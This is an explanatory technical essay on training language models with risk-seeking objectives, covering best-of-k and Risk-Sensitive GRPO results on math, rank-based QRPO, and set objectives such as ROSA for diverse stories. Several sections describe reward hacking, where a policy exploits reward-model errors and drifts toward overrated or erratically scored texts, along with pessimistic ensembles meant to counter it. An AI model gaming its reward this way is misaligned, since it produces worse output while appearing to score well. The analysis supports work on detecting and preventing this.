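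Ordinary training can make a model's best output less likely. Suppose a policy writes a good story scored 0.6 with probability 0.90, a bad one scored 0 with probability 0.09 and a brilliant one scored 1.0 with probability 0.01. The mean score is 0.55, so the brilliant story has an advantage of +0.45 and the good one only +0.05. But the policy writes the good story 90 times as often, so the good story gets ten times as strong a push in total. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the brilliant story becomes less likely. At β = 4, its advantage is about 94 times that of the good story, which is just enough to make it more likely.

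The paper proves that, in bandit problems generally, the ordinary gradient can lower the probability of the best action, whereas a large enough β always raises it. Beyond some point, though, increasing β makes the improvement smaller, because the advantage includes a factor of 1/β.

### Results on mathematics

Jiang, Huang and colleagues trained five language models on math problems and tested them on six sets of competition problems. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32, in percent, for the five combinations of model and training data with complete published averages.

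| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | Risk-Sensitive GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, deepmath103k | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, deepmath103k | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, dapo17k | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math12k | 4.9 / 28.7 | 23.7 / 41.8 | 24.8 / 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, math12k | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

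Pass@32 rose by 1.6 to 5.0 points over GRPO, and the researchers report an average gain of about 4 points. Pass@1 stayed level for the smallest model and rose by 1 to 3 points for the others. These gains are consistent, but five of the six test sets have only 30 or 40 problems each, so a 4-point average gain could come from about seven more solved problems across those five sets. The paper's table has no margins of error.

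Risk-Sensitive GRPO did not clearly beat other ways of training for pass@k. In each of three direct comparisons, another method had a higher average pass@32 but a lower pass@1. For example, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with deepmath103k, a method by Mahdavi and colleagues reached 51.0% on pass@32 and 26.2% on pass@1, while Risk-Sensitive GRPO reached 48.3% and 28.6%. Walder and Karkhanis's method, whose training collapsed in this comparison, did worse than plain GRPO on both measures.

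With more than 256 attempts, three models solved fewer problems after GRPO training than before it, but more after Risk-Sensitive GRPO. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, Risk-Sensitive GRPO did better than GRPO with many attempts but still failed to beat the starting model. Llama fell short at just 32 attempts on some tests. On MATH500, the largest test set, its pass@32 was 89.6% before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after Risk-Sensitive GRPO. The researchers suspect that the best policy was too far from where these two models started.

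To see where the gains came from, Jiang, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,024 solutions per problem from one of the 7-billion-parameter models. Of all the problems, 8% were never solved under GRPO but sometimes solved under Risk-Sensitive GRPO, and 3% showed the reverse. The risk-sensitive model also gave more distinct final answers. The researchers take this as a sign of more varied reasoning, but each problem has only one correct answer, so the additional answers must be almost entirely wrong. Wrong answers do little harm when a checker can discard them. A policy that always wrote its single highest-scoring text would also maximize any of these objectives, even though its output would have no variety.

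### When the score is a learned judgment of prose

None of these experiments scored prose with a learned reward model. Walder and Karkhanis say researchers have moved from subjective signals toward tasks with checkable answers partly because of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward. A reward model for stories provides a subjective signal, and its errors matter more when training favors the best scores.

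If a policy's scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected highest score among 16 samples is about μ + 1.77σ. The upper-tail mean and the exponential objective also rise with σ, so a policy can raise any of the three by spreading out its scores. A wider spread means that some outputs really are better if the scores come from a reliable checker, but with a reward model it may reflect either real differences in quality or scoring errors.

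Suppose quality and scoring error are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts then has a score about 2.5 above the mean, but its quality is only 1.25 above the mean. If the policy shifts toward unusual texts that the reward model scores more erratically, and the standard deviation of the errors doubles, the best score rises to about 3.9 above the mean while the quality of that draft falls to 0.8 above it. The policy has improved on the training objective, but the draft it would be chosen for is worse. Training on the average score doesn't reward erratic scoring, although the policy can still exploit texts that the reward model consistently overrates.

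Petersen and colleagues tested their method by adding random noise to the reward for one formula, and the recovery rate stayed stable even when the noise was large. But they drew new noise for each evaluation, so a poor formula that scored well by chance would usually score badly the next time. A reward model that overrates a particular story will overrate it every time, so scoring it again can't correct the error. The comparison by Fein and colleagues, in which readers only modestly preferred the top-scoring stories, is a better guide for fiction. A developer who trains on the best of many drafts should therefore have people read the selected drafts, or at least score them with a reward model that wasn't used in training.

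Graded scores also change which prompts the policy learns from. In mathematics, these objectives concentrate on problems that the model rarely solves. A request for a story has no pass rate, so its influence depends on how far its best draft outscores the others. If four drafts score 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73, the best-of-4 advantage is 0.01, compared with 0.4 in our example. A prompt with one unusually high score could therefore outweigh dozens of prompts with consistently good drafts, whether that score came from a brilliant story or a scoring error.

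The scale of the scores also matters, especially for Risk-Sensitive GRPO. Adding a constant to every score has no effect on any of these methods, which helps because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. Multiplying the scores by ten only multiplies the best-of-4 advantages by ten, but in Risk-Sensitive GRPO it shifts the balance between drafts as much as multiplying β by ten would. If the reward model had scored our drafts 2, 4, 6 and 10, the advantages at β = 2 would be about −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +1.5, so the method would barely distinguish the second-best draft from the worst. The β of 2 that worked for right-or-wrong answers therefore can't be assumed to work for a reward model with a different scale.

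A risk-seeking objective over outputs does not help divisive stories if each score is an average across readers. Training would still favor story A over story B, however large we made β or k. To favor B, the developer would have to score each text by the upper tail of its predicted ratings. Whether to train on the policy's average output or its best ones is a separate choice.

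## What makes training on upper tails unstable?

Training on a policy's best outputs can go wrong even when those outputs are what the developer wants. A few drafts determine most of each update, which makes the updates noisy, and some of those drafts score high only because the reward model overrated them. Remedies exist for both problems, but researchers have tested them mostly on mathematics and chat.

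### Most of each batch goes unused

Training on only the top 5% of outputs discards 950 of every 1,000. The remaining 50 may be enough for a search over short formulas, but language-model training typically samples far fewer drafts per prompt. Walder and Karkhanis sampled 16, and 5% of 16 is less than one draft. With 20 drafts, only the best one contributes. Pooling drafts from many prompts would put more of them in the top 5%, but the cut-off would then mostly select drafts from prompts that tend to get high scores, not the policy's best drafts for each prompt.

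If scores follow a normal distribution and a parameter change raises every score equally, the mean and the upper-tail mean rise at the same rate, so their gradients contain the same signal. Most of the noise comes from parts of ∇log π unrelated to the score, and its variance is proportional to the average squared weight given to a draft. Under these assumptions, training on the top 20% gives about 2.7 times the variance of ordinary training, the top 5% about 6 times, and the top 1% about 21 times. A developer would need to increase the number of drafts by the same factor to estimate the gradient equally well.

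Averaging over subsets of the batch reduces the problem. With 16 drafts and a best-of-8 objective, there are 12,870 subsets of eight, and nine drafts are the best in at least one of them, so nine contribute to the update. With a best-of-16 objective, there is only one subset, so only one draft contributes. Walder and Karkhanis compared the two objectives on math problems with Gemma 2 9B. Training for the best of 8 reached 48.4% on pass@16, while training for the best of 16 reached 44.8%, even though it targets pass@16 directly. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the best-of-8 version solved 84% of the training puzzles at least once, against 22% for the best-of-16 version. Walder and Karkhanis presume that higher gradient variance explains the difference. For a writing model, this suggests keeping k in a best-of-k objective well below the number of drafts per prompt, even if users will choose from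 a larger set.

### Too much risk-seeking slows learning

Risk-Sensitive GRPO gives every draft some weight, but Jiang, Huang and colleagues proved for bandit problems that raising β beyond some threshold makes each update improve the best action by less. For the four drafts scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, the best draft's advantage is 0.52 at β = 2 and 0.50 at β = 4, then falls to 0.35 at β = 8 and 0.19 at β = 16. It falls because the best draft's exponential can never be more than four times the average of the four, so its advantage can't exceed 3/β. Raising the learning rate would restore the size of the update, but by β = 16 the other three drafts have almost identical negative advantages, so the update carries little information beyond which draft scored highest.

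Jiang, Huang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on math problems at β values of 0, 2, 4 and 8. At higher values, the models solved more of the training problems at least once, but their average training reward grew more slowly. On the test problems, risk-seeking training raised pass@32 by about 5% and kept pass@1 about the same as ordinary training did. The researchers judged a β of 2 the best compromise because it also improved pass@1 by 1% to 2% on the larger model. They suggest that slower reward growth might help by preventing overfitting.

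In their bandit problem, by contrast, the policy needed a β of at least 4 to escape the good but suboptimal solution. Jiang, Huang and colleagues also tried varying β, which might combine the benefits of high and low values. They decayed it gradually, switched abruptly to ordinary training, and used larger values for harder prompts, but none of these gave better pass@1 than a fixed β of 2. Walder and Karkhanis had more success lowering k partway through training, so the failure may depend on the method or the models.

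### Weights that are never negative

The advantages in Walder and Karkhanis's experiments are zero or positive, because each one measures how far a draft outscores the drafts it is compared with and counts any shortfall as zero. Jiang, Huang and colleagues tested this method with k = 4 and saw the policy's entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, and it is zero for a policy that always writes the same text. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 16.7% on pass@1 and 36.6% on pass@32, against 21.4% and 37.5% for GRPO. The researchers blame the lack of negative advantages.

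Suppose a policy writes two equally good stories with equal probability, and training gives every sampled story a weight of +1. The updates cancel out on average, but each one makes the story that was just sampled more likely to be sampled again. Over many updates, chance alone can leave the policy writing only one of the stories. Subtracting 1 from each weight removes this drift without changing the average update.

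Jiang, Huang and colleagues tested the same formula that Walder and Karkhanis used in their own experiments, apart from a constant factor. But Walder and Karkhanis reported the opposite effect on entropy. When they trained Gemma 2 on 12,000 math problems, higher k gave higher entropy and more solved problems. The two teams used different models, data and training settings, and neither isolated the cause of the disagreement. Walder and Karkhanis also published a version whose weights can be negative. They recommended trying both versions but preferred the nonnegative one because it had the lowest variance on their toy problem. They did find that ordinary training diverged unless they subtracted a baseline.

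In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues trace the instability to the baseline, which is too low and leaves the weights positive on average. This adds noise and, they warn, may steer training toward worse outputs. The objective is not at fault, since *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) confirms that Walder and Karkhanis's updates increase pass@k on average.

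The obvious fix is to subtract the average weight of the other drafts, but this biases the gradient, because each draft helps determine the weights of its rivals. Takashiro and colleagues instead recalculate the rivals' weights as if the draft had never been in the batch. The resulting advantage has a simple meaning:

A(y) = average best score in groups of k that include y − average best score in groups of k that exclude y

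These advantages always add up to zero. For our four drafts with k = 2, Walder and Karkhanis's weights are 0, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.30. On the same scale, the centered weights are −0.10, −0.10, −0.03 and +0.23. The correction requires k to be smaller than the number of drafts, because otherwise every group would include every draft.

Takashiro and colleagues compared the two versions on math problems with k = 2. By the end of training, centering had reduced estimated gradient variance by 77.4% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It raised average pass@256 by 2.4% on that model and by 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

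The comparison by Jiang, Huang and colleagues also supports centering. It includes a method by Chen and colleagues that, according to Takashiro and colleagues, uses the same centered weights divided by their group's standard deviation. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues' method reached 20.9% on pass@1 and 41.2% on pass@32, well above the uncentered version. The evidence that positive weights cause collapse is mixed, but centering takes little computation, so a developer who trains on the best of k drafts has good reason to use it.

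### The highest scores contain the largest errors

Better gradient estimates can't correct a reward model that scores the wrong texts highly. Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good stories, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The highest-scoring story is then the one with the largest error, and its score is too high by 1.77σ on average. The average is 1.03σ with four stories and 2.34σ with 64.

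Selection also favors the kinds of text that the reward model scores least reliably. If eight of the 16 stories are conventional and eight are experimental, with errors twice as large for the experimental ones, an experimental story gets the highest score about 86% of the time. A developer might mistake the resulting change in style for growing creativity, even though the stories are no better than before.

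An upper quantile of predicted ratings can add a further bias before any selection takes place. Suppose a reward model predicts a mean of 6 for two stories, and readers' ratings of each have a standard deviation of 1.5. The readers' 0.9 quantile is then 7.9 for both. The model has seen many stories like one of them, so its own uncertainty about the mean has a standard deviation of only 0.5. For the other, unfamiliar story, that uncertainty is 2. If the predicted distribution combines reader disagreement with model uncertainty, the variances add:

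- **Familiar story:** the total standard deviation is √(1.5² + 0.5²) = 1.58, so the predicted 0.9 quantile is 8.0.
- **Unfamiliar story:** the total is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, so the predicted quantile is 9.2.

The unfamiliar story gains 1.2 points because the reward model's prediction for it is more uncertain. An objective based on the predicted mean gives no such bonus, although selection can still favor stories whose predicted mean is too high.

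### Pessimism about the reward model

Researchers who study reward hacking usually want the opposite treatment of uncertainty, in which a text scores lower when the reward model is unsure about it. Coste and colleagues proposed an early version in 2023, using an ensemble of reward models. As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, recount, they compared three ways of combining the scores and found that the pessimistic ones reduced reward hacking. Take the experimental poem that five reward models scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5:

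| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | mean of the five scores | 3 |
| Worst case | lowest of the five scores | 1 |
| Variance penalty, weight 0.5 | 3 − 0.5 × 2.5 | 1.75 |

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules come from one formula or approximate it. They imagine an adversary who can shift the predicted distribution toward low scores but incurs a penalty for moving it far from the original. The adversary minimizes the expected score plus this penalty, and the minimum is −κ log E[e^(−r/κ)], the risk-averse exponential utility that Dorka used, with λ = 1/κ. A large κ gives the average score and a very small κ gives the worst case. If the predicted scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2κ).

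The same paper derives an optimistic counterpart, μ + σ²/(2κ), by averaging over the uncertainty inside the usual KL-penalized objective, without an adversary. With σ = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, a text gains 1.25 points under the optimistic formula and loses 1.25 under the pessimistic one. The researchers use the KL weight for κ for simplicity, but a developer could set the amount of pessimism separately.

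The paper contains no experiments, but it identifies several ways pessimism can fail in practice. With five reward models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. The normal approximation can also give a text a lower score than any model in the ensemble did. Reward models trained on similar data can share mistakes. If all five overrate ornate prose, they will agree, and ornate prose will not be penalized.

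*RewardUQ* describes newer methods that filter out uncertain samples or penalize them. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ensembles or prompted language models to build uncertainty into policy optimization. Standard GRPO treats reliable and unreliable scores alike, so *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reweights each draft's advantage according to the uncertainty of its score. It estimates that uncertainty by predicting quantiles and calibrating them with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to adjust a range until it contains the true score at a chosen rate. It reports less reward hacking than standard GRPO on three chat datasets.

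Pessimism could defeat the purpose of a risk-seeking writing model if it penalizes disagreement among raters. A conformal range can be wide because raters disagree, even when the model has plenty of data, so reducing the influence of texts with wide ranges could weaken learning from a story like B. Even a penalty based only on model uncertainty tends to penalize original stories, because they are often the least like the training data. The developer has to decide how much originality to give up for protection against false positives.

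A sensible compromise is to be risk-seeking about readers and risk-averse about the reward model. Each member of an ensemble would predict the readers' top-20% mean for a story, and the story's score would be the average prediction minus a multiple of the standard deviation among members. Suppose five members predict 8.8, 9.0, 9.0, 9.1 and 9.1 for the first story, and 7, 8.5, 10, 10 and 10 for the second. The second has the higher average, 9.1 against 9.0, but subtracting one standard deviation gives 8.9 for the first and 7.8 for the second. The first story scores higher because the members agree more closely on its high top-20% mean. The method needs reward models trained on several readers' ratings per text, so that each member learns the spread among readers. It would not correct errors that all the members share.

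### Ranks in place of scores

The scale of the scores is another source of instability. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO) addresses this by replacing a text's score with its rank, R_q(x, y), the share of the starting policy's outputs for the same prompt that score no higher. A text at the 90th percentile gets 0.9 whether the reward model's scores run from 0 to 1 or from −50 to 50.

The method starts from the known formula for the policy that maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty, π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/κ) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of e^(r/κ) over the starting policy's outputs. If we knew Z(x), we could train the policy to match this solution one text at a time. But Z(x) is hard to estimate from samples because rare, high-scoring texts dominate the average. The paper calculates that with normally distributed scores of standard deviation 1 and κ = 0.1,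 a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

Ranks avoid this problem because they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when scores vary continuously. Z then equals κ(e^(1/κ) − 1) for every prompt, and the training loss is

E[(R_q(x, y) − κ log Z − κ log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)])²]

At κ = 0.1, the loss trains the policy to make a top-ranked text 10 times as likely as before and a median text about a fifteenth as likely. Texts above roughly the 77th percentile become more likely. The training texts can come from an existing dataset. Before training starts, the developer samples outputs from the starting policy and scores them to calculate the ranks. The researchers found that using more of these reference outputs improved the results.

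They compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs of outputs, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed an average of 20.9% of test cases before this training, 30.2% after DPO and 32.7% after QRPO. The reported margins are ±1.4 for DPO and ±1.0 for QRPO, so the lead only suggests that QRPO is better. They also report that QRPO consistently had the best reward-model scores and the best results on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, and that it favored long answers less than DPO did.

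For stories, ranking would stop a single extreme score from dominating training. If we rank each set separately, drafts scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 get the same ranks as drafts scored 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73. But this means a brilliant story gets no more credit than one that barely beats the other drafts, and meaningless differences between nearly identical scores become full steps in rank.

QRPO still maximizes an average, so it is not risk-seeking. Moving a text from the 40th to the 50th percentile raises the reward as much as moving it from the 89th to the 99th. Improving a text that is already near the top usually raises its rank only slightly, as with the reader percentiles behind Borda counts.

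A developer could make the objective risk-seeking by transforming the ranks, and the method would still keep Z exact. For example, a reward of 1 for texts in the top 5% and 0 for the rest gives Z = 0.95 + 0.05e^(1/κ). The scale would stay fixed, but finding the 95th percentile reliably would take many reference outputs per prompt. If the training texts came from the starting policy, only one in 20 would get a reward. An overrated story would still rank near the top, because changing the scale doesn't change which texts the reward model scores highest.

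## When do these objectives make outputs more diverse?

If an objective gives each text one score, a policy that always writes the top-scoring text does at least as well as any varied policy. This holds for mean ratings and for every risk-seeking score discussed so far. To preserve variety during training, a developer has to keep the policy close to a varied starting point, reward variety directly, or judge several texts together for each reader.

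### Why one score favors one text

Let s(y) be the score of text y, such as its mean rating, the 0.9 quantile of readers' ratings, the mean of their top 20% or the delight probability. The average score of a policy's texts can't exceed the highest s(y), and the policy reaches that maximum by writing the same top-scoring text every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that neither better exploration nor a reward that captured people's preferences perfectly would prevent it. They say researchers have observed it in several tasks, including story generation.

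With stories A, B and C, a policy that maximizes the mean rating always produces A, and one that maximizes the 0.8 quantile always produces B. B and C tie on the 0.9 quantile, so any mix of the two is optimal, but a mix scores no higher than either story alone. Moving from the mean to an upper tail of readers' ratings therefore changes which story the policy repeats but doesn't reward it for varying its stories.

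Training on the best of n drafts has the same optimum, because the best of n scores can't exceed the top score either. More policies maximize the upper-tail mean over outputs. With α = 20%, a policy that writes the top story a fifth of the time already has the maximum score whether its other stories are varied, identical or bad, so the objective allows variety but doesn't reward it.

All this applies to each prompt separately. A collapsed policy can still write one story about a lighthouse and a different one about a dragon, but someone who asks for a lighthouse story twice will get the same story both times.

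### What the KL penalty preserves

The KL penalty changes the optimum to the starting policy reweighted by e^(s(y)/κ), the formula that QRPO starts from. For any two texts a and b, this gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · e^((s(a) − s(b))/κ)

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior and the score as the evidence. In their view, this explains why penalized training can keep the starting policy's fluency and diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy gives nonzero probability to every text the starting policy could generate, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, another name for the same problem.

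A nonzero probability can still be negligible. Suppose the starting policy produces A, B and C equally often, and we score them by their mean ratings of 7.0, 6.2 and 6.4. At κ = 1, the optimal policy produces them about 50%, 22% and 27% of the time. At κ = 0.1, it produces A 99.7% of the time.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that common settings make collapse the correct solution to the training problem. At κ = 0.001, a score advantage of 0.01 multiplies a text's probability relative to its rival's by about 22,000. Giving two texts equal scores does little for diversity either, because it leaves their starting ratio unchanged. If the starting policy writes a sentimental story 99 times as often as a comic one with the same score, so does the optimal policy, whatever the value of κ.

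*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes raising the scores of good but rare texts until the formula makes them as likely as good common ones. The comic story would need κ · log 99 added to its score, or 0.46 at κ = 0.1. The paper reports that this improved diversity without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The developer has to decide which texts count as good, and a reward model that overrates a rare story would cause the policy to write it more often.

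Researchers disagree about the cause of collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual direction averages over the policy's own texts, so a policy is penalized little for leaving out an entire kind of good text. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues find that the strength of the KL penalty and the size of the score gaps matter more, and that their remedy works with either direction. The 99-to-1 example supports their finding, because that ratio is the exact optimum and a better optimizer would not change it.

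*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to maximizing average reward. A KL penalty opposes this pressure but doesn't remove its source. The paper instead divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, which leads to a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. A story scored 8 would then appear twice as often as a story scored 4, but a thousand stories scored 4 would together appear 500 times as often as the story scored 8.

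### Variety that lasts only during training

A policy can stay varied for a long time even if the training objective's optimum is a single text. Suppose one story scores 1.0, another scores 0.9, and the policy writes each half the time. The expected best score among eight drafts is 0.9996, so dropping the weaker story would barely improve it. The average score is only 0.95, so ordinary training, which maximizes the average, keeps pushing the policy toward the better story.

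*Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) reports that, in earlier work on a toy problem with fixed rewards, maximizing the best of several attempts encouraged exploration by reshaping the gradients and slowing convergence. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) use a related objective to make game-playing agents try more actions. They note that an agent with no chance to retry should choose the action it currently estimates to be best.

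Variety measured after best-of-n training, such as the extra distinct answers that Risk-Sensitive GRPO produced in mathematics, may therefore depend on when training stopped.

Texts with equal scores can also disappear during training. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) analyzes how three algorithms treat several correct solutions to one problem. STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, raises the probability of the most common one fastest, until it dominates. GRPO preserves the solutions' relative probabilities on average, but random sampling gradually shifts them and GRPO doesn't correct the shifts. DPO pushes the probabilities toward equality, but it doesn't distinguish different ideas from different wordings of the same idea.

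### Giving each reader a choice of drafts

Suppose half of all readers love a ghost story and dislike a comedy, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Each story then has a 50% chance of delighting a randomly chosen reader. An objective that scores texts separately therefore gives the same score to producing only the ghost story, only the comedy or any mix of the two.

If the policy writes two drafts and we count only the one that a randomly chosen reader likes better, always writing the ghost story delights 50% of readers. Choosing between the two stories with equal probability for each draft delights 75%, because a reader is disappointed only when both drafts are the story they don't like, which happens a quarter of the time.

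This is a set objective, which we can write as

E over drafts of E over readers of [maxᵢ u(yᵢ, z)]

We have to take the maximum over drafts for each reader first, then average over readers. If we instead average each draft's ratings first and then take the maximum, every pair of drafts scores 50% and mixing has no advantage.

Search engines face a similar problem. If 60% of people who search for "jaguar" want the car and 40% want the animal, ranking pages by their individual chance of being relevant puts two car pages at the top and satisfies 60% of users. Showing one page of each kind satisfies everyone. *Less is More* (Chen and Karger, 2006) showed that ranking by individual relevance maximizes the number of relevant results, but isn't optimal for users who need only a few of them.

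Radlinski, Kleinberg and Joachims (2008), in *Learning Diverse Rankings with Multi-Armed Bandits*, developed algorithms that learn a diverse ranking from users' clicks by maximizing the probability that the top k results include a relevant one. A policy that writes its drafts independently can't coordinate them the way a search engine can when it puts one page of each kind in its list. In the example, half of the policy's pairs of drafts are duplicates, so it delights 75% of readers instead of 100%.

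### Randomized Objectives, Set Actions

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, turned the set objective into a training method for language models. They call it Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA). It replaces the single reward function with a probability distribution over reward functions. For a writing model, each function R could represent one reader's ratings or one group's tastes. ROSA samples n drafts independently and maximizes

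J = E over drafts of E over R of [maxᵢ R(yᵢ)]

With one reward function, this is ordinary best-of-n training. With several reward functions and an average instead of the maximum, it is ordinary training on the average score.

The gradient uses the advantage of Tang and colleagues, calculated for each reward function and then averaged:

Aᵢ = E over R of [maxⱼ R(yⱼ) − max over j ≠ i of R(yⱼ)]

The update adds up Aᵢ · ∇log π(yᵢ) over the drafts, where Aᵢ is the advantage of draft yᵢ. If a policy writes three copies of the ghost story and one comedy, removing any one ghost story still leaves its fans with a copy, so all three copies have an advantage of 0. Removing the comedy leaves half of all readers without a story they love, so its advantage is 0.5. Training then makes the comedy more likely. If a batch contains at least two copies of each story, all the advantages are 0.

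GX-Chen and colleagues prove that this leads to an even mix in a simplified case. There are m equally common groups, each of which gives a reward of 1 to its own favorite text and 0 to everything else. If pᵢ is the probability of writing group i's favorite, the objective is

J = (1/m) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

J increases with pᵢ at the rate (n/m)(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). For any n of at least 2, this rate is higher for less likely favorites, so shifting probability toward them raises J until every pᵢ equals 1/m. With n = 1, the rate is the same for every favorite, so spreading probability among them does not raise J.

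Any n from 2 upward gives the same optimum here, but n affects how fast training approaches it. With many drafts, nearly every group finds its favorite in every batch, so the gradient almost vanishes. The curvature of the objective at the optimum is proportional to n(n − 1)(1 − 1/m)^(n−2), where m is the number of groups. For two groups, it peaks at three or four drafts and falls to about 0.5% of that peak at 16. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest choosing n between 2 and 2m, but a developer rarely knows how many groups of readers there are.

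They also prove that, in the same simplified case, the even mix remains optimal if the maximum is replaced by any function that increases with each extra draft a group likes, but by less each time. One such function, a softmax, gives some credit to more of the drafts and so avoids most of the zero advantages.

### Groups of unequal size

If group i makes up a share αᵢ of the audience, the optimal policy serves only the k largest groups and writes each one's favorite with probability

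pᵢ = 1 − (k − 1) · αᵢ^(−1/(n−1)) / Σⱼ αⱼ^(−1/(n−1))

The sum covers those k groups, and k is the largest number for which every probability is positive. For groups of 70% and 30%, the formula gives these results:

| Drafts per reader | Optimal mix | Delighted by at least one draft | Delighted by one random draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100/0 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 70/30 | 79% | 58% |
| 4 | 57/43 | 94% | 53% |
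| 8 | 53/47 | 99.6% | 51% |

The mix becomes more even as n grows because the majority is already very likely to find its favorite, so extra probability is worth more to the minority. The policy may still never write a small group's favorite. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, it never writes the smallest group's favorite at n = 2 or n = 3, but does so 11% of the time at n = 4.

The last column of the table conflicts with the paper's claim that ROSA produces diversity without sacrificing expected reward. The claim holds when every group's favorite has the same average score, as happens in the simplified case when the groups are equally large. In the 70/30 example, a reader who gets a single draft is better off with a policy that always writes the majority's favorite.

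The proofs also omit stories that everyone finds fairly good. Suppose all readers value a third, safe story at 0.7, while the ghost story and the comedy are each worth 1 to half of readers and 0 to the rest. With two drafts, the best policy writes the safe story 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. The expected value of the better draft is then 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the safe story alone and 0.75 for an even mix of the other two. With four drafts, the safe story's share falls to 14%. The set objective therefore keeps the safe story in case no draft is the reader's favorite, but uses it less as the number of drafts grows.

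### What ROSA achieved in experiments

None of the experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues used fiction or human readers. In the first, they trained a small network to continue a list of three integers. One reward function gave +1 if all the new integers matched the last one in being odd or even, −1 if they were all the opposite, and 0 for a mixture. A second reward function reversed the signs. The two rewards cancel exactly, so ordinary training had no signal and left the network's pass@k curve unchanged. Multiplying the average reward by a diversity score didn't help, because the average was zero. ROSA's policies were right about half the time with one sample and produced both kinds of answer as the number of samples grew. Training used 16 samples per prompt, far above the suggested range for two reward functions. Real readers' tastes rarely cancel exactly, so ordinary training would usually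 have some signal.

The second experiment is closer to writing. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B on 7,500 math problems with four equally weighted reward functions. Each rewarded only correct answers within its own length range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. Ordinary training mostly produced answers in the second range. ROSA produced answers in all four and was just as accurate overall.

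In the published examples, a ROSA-trained model answered the same simple calculation once in 196 characters and once in 4,245. The long answer repeats the same steps several times and adds remarks about why complex numbers matter. The model learned to vary the property that the reward functions disagreed about, but didn't necessarily produce new ideas. If a writing model's reward functions differed mainly in their preferred length or amount of dialogue, ROSA might vary only those.

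In the third experiment, eight simulated judges each had a target answer to a math problem, but only six, three or one had the right target. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than ordinary training and two pessimistic methods, one using the lowest of the eight verdicts and the other their mean minus one standard deviation. A model trained this way with ROSA also had higher pass@k on a newer set of competition problems, AIME 2025.

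The comparison with pessimism is less informative than it looks. No answer can satisfy all eight judges if some have different targets, so the lowest verdict is always zero and the method that uses it never receives a reward. The other method gives a correct answer a negative score whenever fewer than half the judges endorse it. With three correct judges, the score is 0.375 − 0.484 = −0.109, which is lower than the score of 0 for an answer that no judge endorses.

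The judges' disagreement also represented errors in the reward rather than differences in taste. Spreading answers over several judges' targets raises the chance that at least one answer is correct, which helps if a checker can identify it.

### Does the variety come from the set or from the varied rewards?

*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduced a similar method, VPO, at about the same time and tested its parts separately. VPO scores each answer on several components, such as whether a route through a maze collects gold and whether it avoids lava. It then draws random weights for the components, finds the best answer in a set under each draw, and averages the results. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this objective is a special case of ROSA.

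A model trained with VPO writes its three answers one after another in a single output, so the later answers can avoid repeating the earlier ones. It could in principle write exactly one ghost story and one comedy. However, this requires longer outputs and a strict format, and VPO assigns one advantage to the whole set, so the training signal doesn't separate the contributions of individual answers.

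The table shows results on the mazes and on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. Diversity here is the average distance between the answers' component scores. The best of 30 is measured on the single score that ordinary training used.

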